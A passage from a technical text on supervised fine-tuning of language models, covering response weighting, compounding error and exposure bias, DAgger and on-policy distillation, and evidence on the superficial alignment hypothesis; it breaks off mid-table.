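### Adjusting to the model's own attempts

A token's probability is only a rough sign of whether the model needs the demonstration. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RASFT*, measure this more directly by having the model attempt the problem. A program checks the attempts, and the share that succeed, $\zeta$, sets the weight of the expert's solution:

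$$W_{\text{expert}} = W_{\min} + (1 - \zeta)(W_{\max} - W_{\min})$$

The method adds the model's correct attempts to the training set with a fixed weight, then rescales all the weights for a problem to add up to 1. Suppose the expert's weight ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, each correct attempt has a weight of 1, and the model makes four attempts. If three succeed, the expert's solution has 0.75 of the total weight of 3.75, or 20%. Its share rises to 56% if only one succeeds and 100% if none do. Wrong attempts affect $\zeta$ but never become training targets.

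RASFT also multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, as DFT does, and reduces the weight of responses that training has already made much more likely. To save computation, it samples attempts only for problems where the loss on the expert's solution is within a moving range, because very easy problems leave little to explore and attempts at very hard ones rarely succeed.

Miao and colleagues trained on 10,000 examples for each subject. The first three rows of the table show average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, and the remaining rows show average accuracy on two coding benchmarks.

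| Model | SFT | DFT | RASFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 13.48 | 24.19 | 27.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 19.38 | 32.06 | 32.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 1.46 | 2.57 | 3.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 52.13 | 59.62 | 60.78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.71 | 63.89 | 65.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 21.70 | 24.15 | 31.63 |

In most rows, scores improve much more from SFT to DFT than from DFT to RASFT, so token weighting accounts for most of the improvement. With the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the attempts added only 0.27 points. They mattered more for the smaller model. Its average fell from 27.72 to 25.05 without them, and to 25.53 when the expert's weight no longer depended on success.

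### Weighting whole responses

Filtering is a simpler way to weight responses, giving a weight of one to those that pass and zero to those that fail. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that SFT on filtered data maximises a lower bound on expected reward.

Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the original responses, and let $R(y)$ be 1 if a response passes the filter and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of the trained model $\pi$ on a prompt is

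$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, R(y) = \sum_y \mu(y)\, \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\, R(y)$$

assuming that $\pi$ writes only responses that $\mu$ could also have written. For every positive $u$, $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Setting $u = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ gives

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_y \mu(y)\, R(y) \log \pi(y) + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum is $\mu$'s success rate multiplied by the average log probability of the responses that passed, which is the SFT objective on the filtered data.

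The inequality is exact when $u = 1$, so the bound is tight while the model still behaves like $\mu$ and gets looser as training moves it away. Qin and Springenberg illustrate the consequence with a choice between two levers. The left one pays off half the time and the right one always does. If $\mu$ pulls each equally often, two thirds of the successes come from the right lever, and a perfect clone of the successes pulls it two thirds of the time. Computing the full bound, with its constant, for several policies shows where it fails:

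| Probability of the right lever | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the original policy) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% (after SFT) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% | 1.000 | minus infinity |

SFT improves on the original policy but stops at a reward of 5/6, because beyond that point the bound falls while the true reward keeps rising. The filtered data contain the left lever's successes without its failures, so nothing in them shows that the lever is unreliable. The same can happen with a sloppy method of solving equations that works half the time. If the clone generates new data and the developer filters and trains again, the right lever's share rises to 80%, and another round raises it to 89%.

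Qin and Springenberg instead weight each successful response by $q(y)/\mu(y)$, where $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained. As the model favours the right lever more, that lever's successes get more weight, and in the example the model ends up always pulling it. These ratios can become extreme in long responses, so the method clips them.

Qin and Springenberg tried the weights on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 1,000 reasoning examples. Compared with plain SFT, the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 56.7% to 66.7%, a gain of three problems out of 30, and the GPQA score rose from 60.6% to 64.1%. The theory fits this experiment only loosely, because a closed model had written the examples and its probabilities were unavailable, so they used the Qwen model's own starting probabilities instead.

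The same bound connects filtering with the choice of token objective. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies it to a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly. If the demonstrator always gives the same one-token response, and the model gives that token probability $p$, the inequality becomes $p \ge 1 + \log p$. DFT maximises the left side and SFT the right. At $p = 0.9$ the right side is 0.895, but at $p = 0.05$ it is −2.0, so the two objectives differ most on low-probability tokens.

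A tighter bound does not guarantee better training. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that DFT is unstable on some tasks and adds a penalty for drifting from a reference model to correct this. In the comparison by Miao and colleagues, the penalty raised the smaller Qwen mathematics model's average from 24.19 to 25.00 but lowered the larger one's from 32.06 to 29.54.

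## Errors that build up over a long output

During SFT, the model predicts each token from the preceding text in the training file, a practice called teacher forcing. In use, it continues from its own text, so one mistake can lead to a context that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Imitation learning researchers call this compounding error, and text generation researchers call it exposure bias. Changing the weights of tokens in the loss does not fix the problem, because each prediction in training still follows text from the file.

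### The quadratic bound

In the worst case, a clone's losses grow with the square of the length of the task, as Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed. Their argument has four premises:

1. Training covers only states that the demonstrator reached.
2. In use, the model's own earlier actions determine which states it reaches.
3. In the demonstrator's states, the model picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability $e$, averaged over the $T$ steps of the task.
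4. After its first different action, the model may get every remaining step wrong.

Suppose the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let $e_t$ be the model's error rate at step $t$ in the demonstrator's states. Until its first mistake, the model visits the same states as the demonstrator would, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $e_t$. That mistake can spoil step $t$ and everything after it, which is $T - t + 1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

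$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\,(T - t + 1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t \;=\; e\,T^2$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. If each error affected only its own step, the bound would be $eT = 0.1$, a hundred times smaller.

The bound of 10 is reachable. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps could mean a 10% chance of a mistake at step 1 and none afterwards. If that mistake ruins all 100 steps, the number of ruined steps is 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average. If the errors are spread evenly over the steps, the sum in the middle of the formula is about 5. Either way, doubling the length at the same error rate roughly quadruples the bound.

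*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the number of errors also grows quadratically while $e$ is small. The formula matches the expected number of wrong entries in a running record of whether a count is odd or even. One slip makes every later entry wrong until a second slip happens to correct the record. At an error rate of 0.001, about 4.7 entries are wrong in a record of 100, and about 284 in a record of 1,000.

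The fourth premise describes the worst case, and in many tasks a mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues define $u$ as the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. They then compare the model with a series of hybrids, each of which hands control to the demonstrator one step earlier than the last. Each extra step of model control adds at most $u$ times the probability that the model and the demonstrator disagree at that step, so the total extra cost is at most $uTe$. But here $e$ has to be the error rate in the states the model itself reaches, which SFT never measures.

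For a driver who drifts towards the edge of the road, $u$ is a few steps of steering. For a model that has answered "Yes" to "Is 91 prime?", $u$ depends on the grader. If only the final answer counts, correcting the mistake takes only a few more tokens, as in "Yes, wait, 7 × 13 is 91, so no". If the grader reads only the first word, even the demonstrator could not repair the answer by continuing it.

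### LeCun's argument

The deep learning researcher Yann LeCun has made a simpler argument about language models. Suppose each token has probability $e$ of taking the response outside the set of correct answers. A response of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1 - e)^T$$

which falls exponentially. With $e = 0.001$, it is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and 0.005% for 10,000. In seminar slides reproduced in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

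The slides also state the assumption that errors are independent. LeCun himself called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Miranda's *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts the algebra and asks whether errors in trained models are independent and impossible to recover from.

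A more general version of the formula needs neither condition. Let $e_t$ be the probability that token $t$ makes a correct response impossible, given that one was still possible before it. By the chain rule, the probability of a correct response is exactly $\prod_t (1 - e_t)$. This falls exponentially only if $e_t$ stays above some fixed level as the response goes on. But most of the risk in a solution may come from a few decisions, such as which equation to set up, while hundreds of tokens that copy or rearrange earlier text add almost none.

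The three columns below show how much the assumptions matter. All of them start from an average error rate of 0.001 per token. In the middle column, half the prompts are easy and cause no errors, and the other half have an error rate of 0.002. In the last column, a model that has gone wrong has a 1% chance at each token of getting back on track, and the output is judged only by whether the model is on track at the end.

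| Tokens | Independent and permanent | Errors only on hard prompts | Recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 56.8% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 50.0% | 90.9% |

When errors are clustered, easy prompts remain unharmed at any output length. Recovery has an even larger effect, assuming that a model is ten times as likely to recover at a given token as to go wrong. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), the rate at which generation loses reliability also depends on the correlations between tokens, so it varies by task.

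Scores on long reasoning problems limit how common fatal errors can be. The largest Olmo 3 Think model solved 78.1% of problems on the 2025 AIME. If its responses averaged 10,000 tokens, LeCun's formula would imply one fatal token in about 40,000. Reasoning models make far more mistakes than that, but they often correct them by redoing a step. LeCun's formula can still fit any single score if $e$ is small enough, so the disagreement is over whether $e$ stays the same as responses get longer and models improve. Tasks that allow no revision, such as playing a chess game move by move, fit his premises better.

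### Exposure bias in text generation

Researchers tried to remove exposure bias through training well before anyone had measured it carefully. In 2015, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling for recurrent networks. At each position, the method randomly picks either the demonstrator's previous token or one sampled from the model to put in the context, and it picks the model's more often as training goes on. The target is always the demonstrator's next token. The method improved results on image captioning and other tasks.

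Later that year, Ferenc Huszár proved that scheduled sampling is inconsistent, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network, the best-scoring model does not match the demonstrator's distribution. This happens because the target was written to follow a different context. For example, if the demonstrators answer "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally often, the model's own first word might replace theirs half the time. When the demonstration is "Los Angeles" and the model samples "New", training teaches it to write "Angeles" after "New". Overall, the target after "New" is "York" 75% of the time and "Angeles" 25%. A model that fits these targets perfectly gives a nonexistent city, "New Angeles" or "Los York", in a quarter of its answers, while a model that fits the original demonstrations perfectly by ordinary maximum likelihood never does.

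He, Zhang and colleagues tested in 2019 how serious exposure bias was. They gave language models prefixes of either real text or text the models had generated, and compared the continuations. If exposure bias were severe, the real prefixes should have led to much better continuations. The continuations were only a little better, and the damage from generated prefixes did not seem to grow along the text. The models also tended to recover from corrupted prefixes.

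Arora, El Asri and colleagues reached a less reassuring conclusion in 2022. They treated generation as imitation learning and measured the extra error that builds up when a model continues from its own text. Errors accumulated, and the accumulation was associated with poorer text. They explained that perplexity misses this because it uses only the demonstrator's contexts. The two findings can be reconciled, because a model can keep writing fluent sentences after a bad prefix and still drift into repetition over several hundred tokens. Both teams worked with models much weaker than today's.

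In 2025, Sinha, Arun and colleagues measured this more cleanly by removing planning and knowledge from the task. They gave models a dictionary that matched words with numbers, and at each turn the models had to look up some words and add their values to a running total. Accuracy on a single step fell as the turns went by, even for models that were almost perfect at first. To separate the effect of earlier errors from that of a longer context, the researchers also rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models got the next step wrong more often when that share was higher. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it.

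This result contradicts the assumption that errors are independent. One error makes the next more likely, which is worse than if they were independent. This fits behavioural cloning well, because in most text a page with many mistakes is followed by more of them, and a good predictor of text should continue in the same way.

Other experiments test whether models correct their own mistakes. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Tsui placed the same errors either in a user's message or in the model's own response. Models that corrected the user's error often left their own uncorrected, a pattern he named the self-correction blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Tsui attributes the blind spot to demonstrations written by people, which mostly contain finished, error-free answers and few examples of writers correcting themselves. In *Spectral Origins of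 the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) look for the causes of the blind spot inside the network.

Asking a model to check its answer does not reliably fix errors either. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave each of three models 500 harder versions of school mathematics problems and studied the 346 errors they made. GPT-3.5, with an accuracy of 66%, corrected its errors at 1.6 times the rate of a stronger model, probably because the stronger model had already avoided careless slips and its remaining errors came from misunderstandings that rechecking did not clear up.

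Current reasoning data include some of the missing examples of recovery from mistakes. QwQ-32B's solutions for Olmo 3 are long, and the filters check the outcome rather than each step, so a solution that goes wrong and then recovers can stay in the dataset. Such a solution shows the student how to recover from states that a polished answer would never reach. But SFT also trains the student to make the mistake, unless the mistaken step is masked out of the loss. The mistakes are also QwQ's, and the student may tend to make different ones.

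### Why length need not matter

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead calculate how good a clone will be after training on $n$ demonstrations with the log loss. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the network can represent its policy exactly, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

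The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy with the lowest log loss on the demonstrations.
- $J$ is a policy's average total reward. The difference on the left is the clone's regret.
- $R$ is the largest total reward that a trajectory can earn, where the smallest is 0.
- $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the network can represent.
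- $\delta$ is the chance that the demonstrations happen to be so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

With a million candidate policies, 2,000 demonstrations, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone's average reward is within 0.07 of the demonstrator's, whether a response has ten tokens or ten thousand.

Length can still matter through $R$ or $\Pi$. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, $R$ is 1 at any length. If every step can earn a point, $R = T$, and the regret grows linearly with length rather than quadratically. A network with separate parameters for each step would have a $\log|\Pi|$ that grows with $T$. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so its $\log|\Pi|$ need not grow with $T$.

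The formula shows which quantities matter, but it is no use for predicting the quality of an actual language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so the bound would drop below 1 only after about 90 billion demonstrations.

#### Hellinger distance

The proof measures the gap between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the squared Hellinger distance,

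$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_y \left(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they have no outcome in common. For demonstrators who split 60/40 between two answers and a model that splits 50/50, it is 0.010. For a model that always gives the first answer, it is 0.45, whereas the forward KL divergence is infinite. Rare responses to which the model gives almost no probability therefore cannot dominate it.

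Minimising the log loss makes this distance small for whole trajectories, for the following reason. Let $P^\pi$ be the distribution over trajectories under policy $\pi$. For a trajectory drawn from the demonstrator, the average of $\sqrt{P^\pi/P^{\pi^*}}$ is $1 - D_H^2/2$. Over $n$ independent trajectories, the average of the product of these ratios is therefore $(1 - D_H^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$ (here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms). A policy fits the data at least as well as the true one only if that product is 1 or more, and by Markov's inequality this happens with probability at most $e^{-nD_H^2/2}$. Allowing for all $|\Pi|$ candidates, the policy that fits best satisfies, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

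$$D_H^2\big(P^{\hat{\pi}}, P^{\pi^*}\big) \;\le\; \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

No factor of $T$ appears because the token losses sum to the log loss of the whole trajectory, and each trajectory counts as one observation.

#### The three steps of the proof

To connect this distance with reward, Foster and colleagues define $\rho(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$ as the probability that, during a run of policy $\pi$, $\pi'$ would have chosen a different action in at least one of the states visited.

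1. The regret is at most $R\,\rho(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi})$. If the clone agrees with the demonstrator at every step, the two earn the same reward. If it disagrees anywhere, it loses at most $R$.
2. For a deterministic demonstrator, $\rho(\hat{\pi} \,\|\, \pi^*)$ is at most $4D_H^2$. The clone is now in control, and its own states are the ones that count.
3. The two versions of $\rho$ are equal. In both, the policies never differ exactly when the clone makes all the demonstrator's choices along the demonstrator's path.

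Together these bound the regret by $4R\,D_H^2$. Substituting the bound on $D_H^2$ gives the theorem, apart from a factor of 2 inside the logarithm.

With text, a deterministic demonstrator has one response to each prompt, and the clone gives that response with some probability $q$. They disagree with probability $1 - q$, whichever of them is writing the response. The squared Hellinger distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{q}$, which is at least $1 - q$. At $q = 0.9$, the squared distance is 0.103 and the probability of a disagreement is 0.1.

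The third step removes the usual problem with changing contexts. Token-by-token error counts can be very different in the demonstrator's states and in the model's states, but both ways of counting give the same answer about whether the whole response contains any departure.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. If the clone errs at an average rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, it may depart from the demonstrator in 10% of trajectories and lose up to 10 points out of 100. Foster and colleagues change the estimate of how often the clone departs at all. The older analysis bounds the average error per step by something proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$, then multiplies by $T$ to allow for a departure at any step. Foster and colleagues cannot improve the per-step bound, but they show that multiplying by $T$ is unnecessary. The probability of any departure in the whole trajectory is also at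 most proportional to $\log|\Pi|/n$, because if the clone makes many errors, they fall in the same few trajectories.

A loss that counts wrong actions can give the same guarantee as the log loss, but only if the clone matches every demonstrated action. If a small error rate remains, regret can be larger by a factor of $T$. With the log loss, any remaining error adds regret in proportion to its size. But the total error over the whole response has to be small, and even tiny gaps per token add up over a long response.

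### Demonstrators who vary their answers

Most SFT data come from people or from models that sample their responses, so the demonstrator is not deterministic. Foster and colleagues then obtain a weaker bound:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \log n \,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out constant factors. The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the demonstrator's random choices change the expected reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared difference between the value of the state and the value of the action the demonstrator took.

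When the square-root term dominates, halving the regret takes four times as many demonstrations, instead of the twice as many needed with a deterministic demonstrator. The total $\sigma^2$ never exceeds $R^2$, so length still does not matter if there is a single reward for the final answer. If a point can be given at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm avoids this in general.

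Much of the variation in text is harmless. Naming a cat "Turnip" one day and "Biscuit" the next adds nothing to $\sigma^2$ if both names are equally good, but a demonstrator who chooses at random between a sound and an unsound method of solving an equation adds a lot.

### Experiments on length

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on four tasks. In each, they recorded the trajectories of an expert neural network and trained a new network of the same design to imitate it. They scaled the rewards so that the maximum total reward was no higher for longer tasks.

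The researchers used deterministic experts and varied episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated stick figure walks to the right, and Beamrider, an Atari game where the player shoots at enemies. As episodes got longer, regret hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. The researchers suggest this is because longer recordings contain more examples for the same number of trajectories. In a driving game with obstacles, longer routes made the clone slightly worse.

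The only text task gave the least favourable result. A small transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every opening bracket was closed in the right order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string. With the number of demonstrations fixed, regret increased with length. Foster and colleagues' explanation is that closing more brackets takes a more complex policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ should grow. As evidence, they show that a complexity measure computed from the sizes of the expert's weights also grew with length, much more than in the driving game.

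That explanation is plausible, but the measure is indirect. Also, in all four experiments the imitator had the same design as the expert, which guaranteed that some setting of its parameters could reproduce the expert exactly. Real SFT often lacks this guarantee.

### When no setting of the parameters fits

A 7-billion-parameter student may be unable to reproduce a 32-billion-parameter teacher, however many demonstrations it gets. This is called misspecification, and it makes the error depend on output length again. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in some cases the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, but minimizing log loss gives a different model, whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2 T$ until it reaches a constant.

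An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a demonstrator has two fixed responses to a prompt, an ordinary one that it gives 99% of the time and an unusual one that it gives 1% of the time. The network can represent only two models, and both get the first token exactly right:

- The specialist copies the ordinary response perfectly, but gives each later token of the unusual response a probability of only 0.135, which is a loss of 2 nats.
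- The generalist follows either response, but has a 1% chance of a wrong token at every position.

| Tokens after the first | Extra loss, specialist | Extra loss, generalist | Correct responses, specialist | Correct responses, generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 99% | 0.004% |

The generalist has the lower log loss at every length, because the specialist predicts the rare response so badly. But at 1,000 tokens, the generalist almost never produces either response without an error, while the specialist does so 99% of the time.

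A different loss per token could reverse the choice in this case, but Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. Let $C$ be the factor by which the trained model's squared distance can exceed that of the best available model, with unlimited data. For any objective that is a sum of losses on single tokens, there are cases in which $C$ grows at least in proportion to $T$. The table illustrates a likely reason. The specialist predicts about 1% of all tokens badly and the generalist errs on about 1%, but the specialist's failures all fall in the same few responses. A sum over tokens does not measure how errors are distributed across responses.

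With the plain log loss, $C$ can even be infinite, because the loss rules out an otherwise excellent model if it gives zero probability to a single demonstrated token. Rohatgi and colleagues fix this by smoothing the probabilities and adding a form of cross-validation, which reduces $C$ to roughly $T$. The smoothing requires the demonstrator's probabilities, which a file of responses doesn't contain.

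A method from statistics called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares whole trajectories, keeps $C$ constant at any length, so the demonstrations contain enough information to find the good model. But the method takes a lot of computing time because it has to solve a difficult problem of minimising and maximising at once. If a standard conjecture in cryptography is true, no efficient algorithm can keep $C$ much below a power of $T$, even for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. With a vocabulary of two tokens, developers could divide $C$ by any constant, but the computation needed would rise steeply as the constant grew.

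These are worst cases, and they don't show how close real language models come to them. But they explain why the theorem of Foster and colleagues is consistent with the failures in robotics. Compounding error is mainly a danger when the model cannot match the demonstrator or has not been trained well enough to do so.

### Training in the model's own states

The most direct remedy is to let the model act and ask the demonstrator what it should have done. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues designed for this:

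1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's own trajectories.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train again, and return to step 2.

Unlike scheduled sampling, DAgger gets a new target for each new context. If the model has written "New", the demonstrator supplies "York", whatever the original response was. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an extra cost of at most about $uT\varepsilon_N$, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected. If the demonstrator can recover quickly from mistakes, this bound grows in proportion to length.

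Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. They trained a controller to steer from screen images, with a person demonstrating and about 1,000 examples per round. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more data, because nearly all the demonstrator's laps were alike and none showed how to return from the edge. With an earlier interactive method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

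In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The model trained to imitate it sometimes ended up right next to an obstacle, a position missing from its training data, and got stuck. DAgger added such positions to the training data, along with the actions the planner would take to get out of them.

In both games the learner was probably too simple to match its demonstrator, because it used linear functions of the image, while the Mario planner could read the game's internal state. The results therefore fit the theory of misspecification but are weak evidence about a large network that can imitate its demonstrator closely. Foster and colleagues prove that when the learner can match the demonstrator exactly and steps share parameters, asking the demonstrator more questions does not, in general, improve how regret depends on length.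 Interaction can still help in particular problems. For example, if the demonstrator's first move is very hard to imitate but any first move is easy to recover from, a learner that can ask questions only needs to learn how to recover.

#### On-policy distillation

For language models, the demonstrator is usually a larger model that can answer as many questions as the developer can pay for. Generalised knowledge distillation, which Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, has the student write a response and compares the two models' probabilities at each of its tokens. If $p$ is the teacher and $\pi$ the student, the loss is

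$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t D\big(p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The developer can choose forward KL, reverse KL or something in between for $D$, and can mix the student's responses with fixed demonstrations. If every response comes from the student and $D$ is reverse KL, the token terms add up to the reverse KL divergence over whole responses. This version is now commonly called on-policy distillation.

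Suppose the student answers "Yes" to "Is 91 prime?" with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.05. When the student samples "Yes", the log ratio at that token is $\log(0.5/0.05)$, or 2.30 nats, and training makes "Yes" less likely. The next comparison comes after "Yes", a state that a file of correct answers would not contain. The teacher may retract the answer, but it may also defend it, because it is continuing from the same mistake. Its probabilities are least reliable after mistakes it would rarely make itself, and these are the states where correction matters most for the student.

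Each round takes more compute than SFT on stored responses, because the student has to generate new text for the teacher to score, but the extra compute can be worth it. The Qwen3 technical report of 2025 compares two ways to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a teacher's written responses. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting point to 74.4% in about 1,800 GPU hours, not counting the compute used to produce the stronger teacher.

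On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so Ishmam and Marino designed WebKD for closed teachers that return only text. Once the student has cloned the teacher, they run it on the training tasks and keep the failed episodes. The teacher reads each one, finds the earliest step that led to the failure, and rewrites the student's responses from there to the end. Each corrected response is for a page the student reached, including pages it reached only because of its mistake.

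In one failed shopping task, the student had just bought juice and needed to report the confirmation code later. Its note to itself recorded only that it was about to click the search box. The teacher changed the click and added the code to the note. The original DAgger would have replaced only the action and left the faulty note in the context for every later step.

The teacher imitates the student's style in its corrections, and the loss gives more weight to reasoning that makes the corrected action more likely. A further penalty keeps the rest of the reasoning close to what the student would have written. On TimeWarp, a set of web tasks whose pages change in appearance, students trained this way scored 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points higher than students trained by behavioural cloning, by reinforcement learning on outcomes, or on the teacher's unadapted edits. The method also needs a second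 phase of student episodes and many calls to a strong commercial model. It depends on that model finding the right step to correct, and Ishmam and Marino's bound on the student's failure rate includes a term for cases where the model misses that step.

Other recent methods differ in who finishes the episode. In on-policy expert correction, which Ishmam and Marino attribute to Lauffer and colleagues, the teacher takes over at the point of failure and completes the task. The episode then ends coherently, but all the states after the takeover are again ones the teacher reached.

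On-policy self-distillation, which several groups proposed in 2026, uses the same model as both teacher and student. As the teacher, it receives extra information, such as a correct solution or detailed feedback on the attempt. Its probabilities with that information become the targets for the student, which doesn't see it. This removes the need for a larger model and keeps the targets close to the student's own way of writing. It works only if the model can use the extra information, and Ishmam and Marino kept an outside teacher because 4-billion-parameter students usually lack the necessary skill on realistic web tasks.

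## Style, knowledge and invented facts

Self-distillation can only bring out skills the student already has, and some researchers believe the same is true of SFT in general. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this view the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment (here, the training that turns a base model into an assistant) teaches it which format to use with users.

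*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis doesn't define "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters rely on unrelated kinds of evidence. Researchers have tested three narrower claims, any of which could be true while the others are false: that a few examples are enough, that fine-tuning changes few of a model's token choices, and that it adds no new ability.

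### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations. They selected 750 from question-and-answer forums, how-to articles and a creative writing forum, wrote 200 in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

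More data of the same kind did not help. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many forum answers, ChatGPT's ratings of its responses stayed flat. But LIMA improved a great deal when the team added just 30 examples of a new kind, dialogues with more than one turn. With no such dialogues in its training data, the model failed in 15 of 42 turns of conversation. With them, it failed in 1 of 46.

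These results support the claim that a few examples are enough, at least for general conversation. They are weaker evidence for the hypothesis as a whole, because raters who compare two responses may reward a good format more than a correct answer. The thousand examples included 13 demonstrations of refusing a harmful request, but LIMA still responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. It recommended a medicine to a user who wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog.

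### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured what fine-tuning changes within a response. They had a fine-tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and response so far, and recorded how it ranked the chosen token.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version and found that 77.7% of the tokens in the chat version's answers were the base model's most likely token, and 92.2% were among its three most likely. The rest were mostly what they call stylistic tokens: polite openings such as "Thank", connectives such as "However", and words that begin a warning or a refusal. The words that carried the facts were mostly the base model's most likely tokens too. The chat version was trained with reinforcement learning as well as SFT,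 but two pairs in which the second model had only SFT gave similar results. Lin and colleagues also report that a strong base model can match some fine-tuned ones if its prompt contains instructions and three well-written example answers.

The percentages understate the change, because the base model always continues from the fine-tuned model's text. It would choose a different token at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were evenly spread, the base model writing on its own would diverge from the fine-tuned model's response after three or four tokens on average. They cluster near the start, so it would probably diverge sooner.

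Stylistic tokens can also affect a response's content. A response that starts with "Sorry" usually withholds the answer, and the word "Wait" prompted corrections in Tsui's experiments.

### Copying a stronger chatbot

If SFT teaches only form, a model trained on a better chatbot's answers should sound more like that chatbot without becoming more accurate. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people posted online (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023).

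The imitators sounded right. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator did so 81% of the time, against 13% for the base model and 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. Accuracy on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%, did not follow:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
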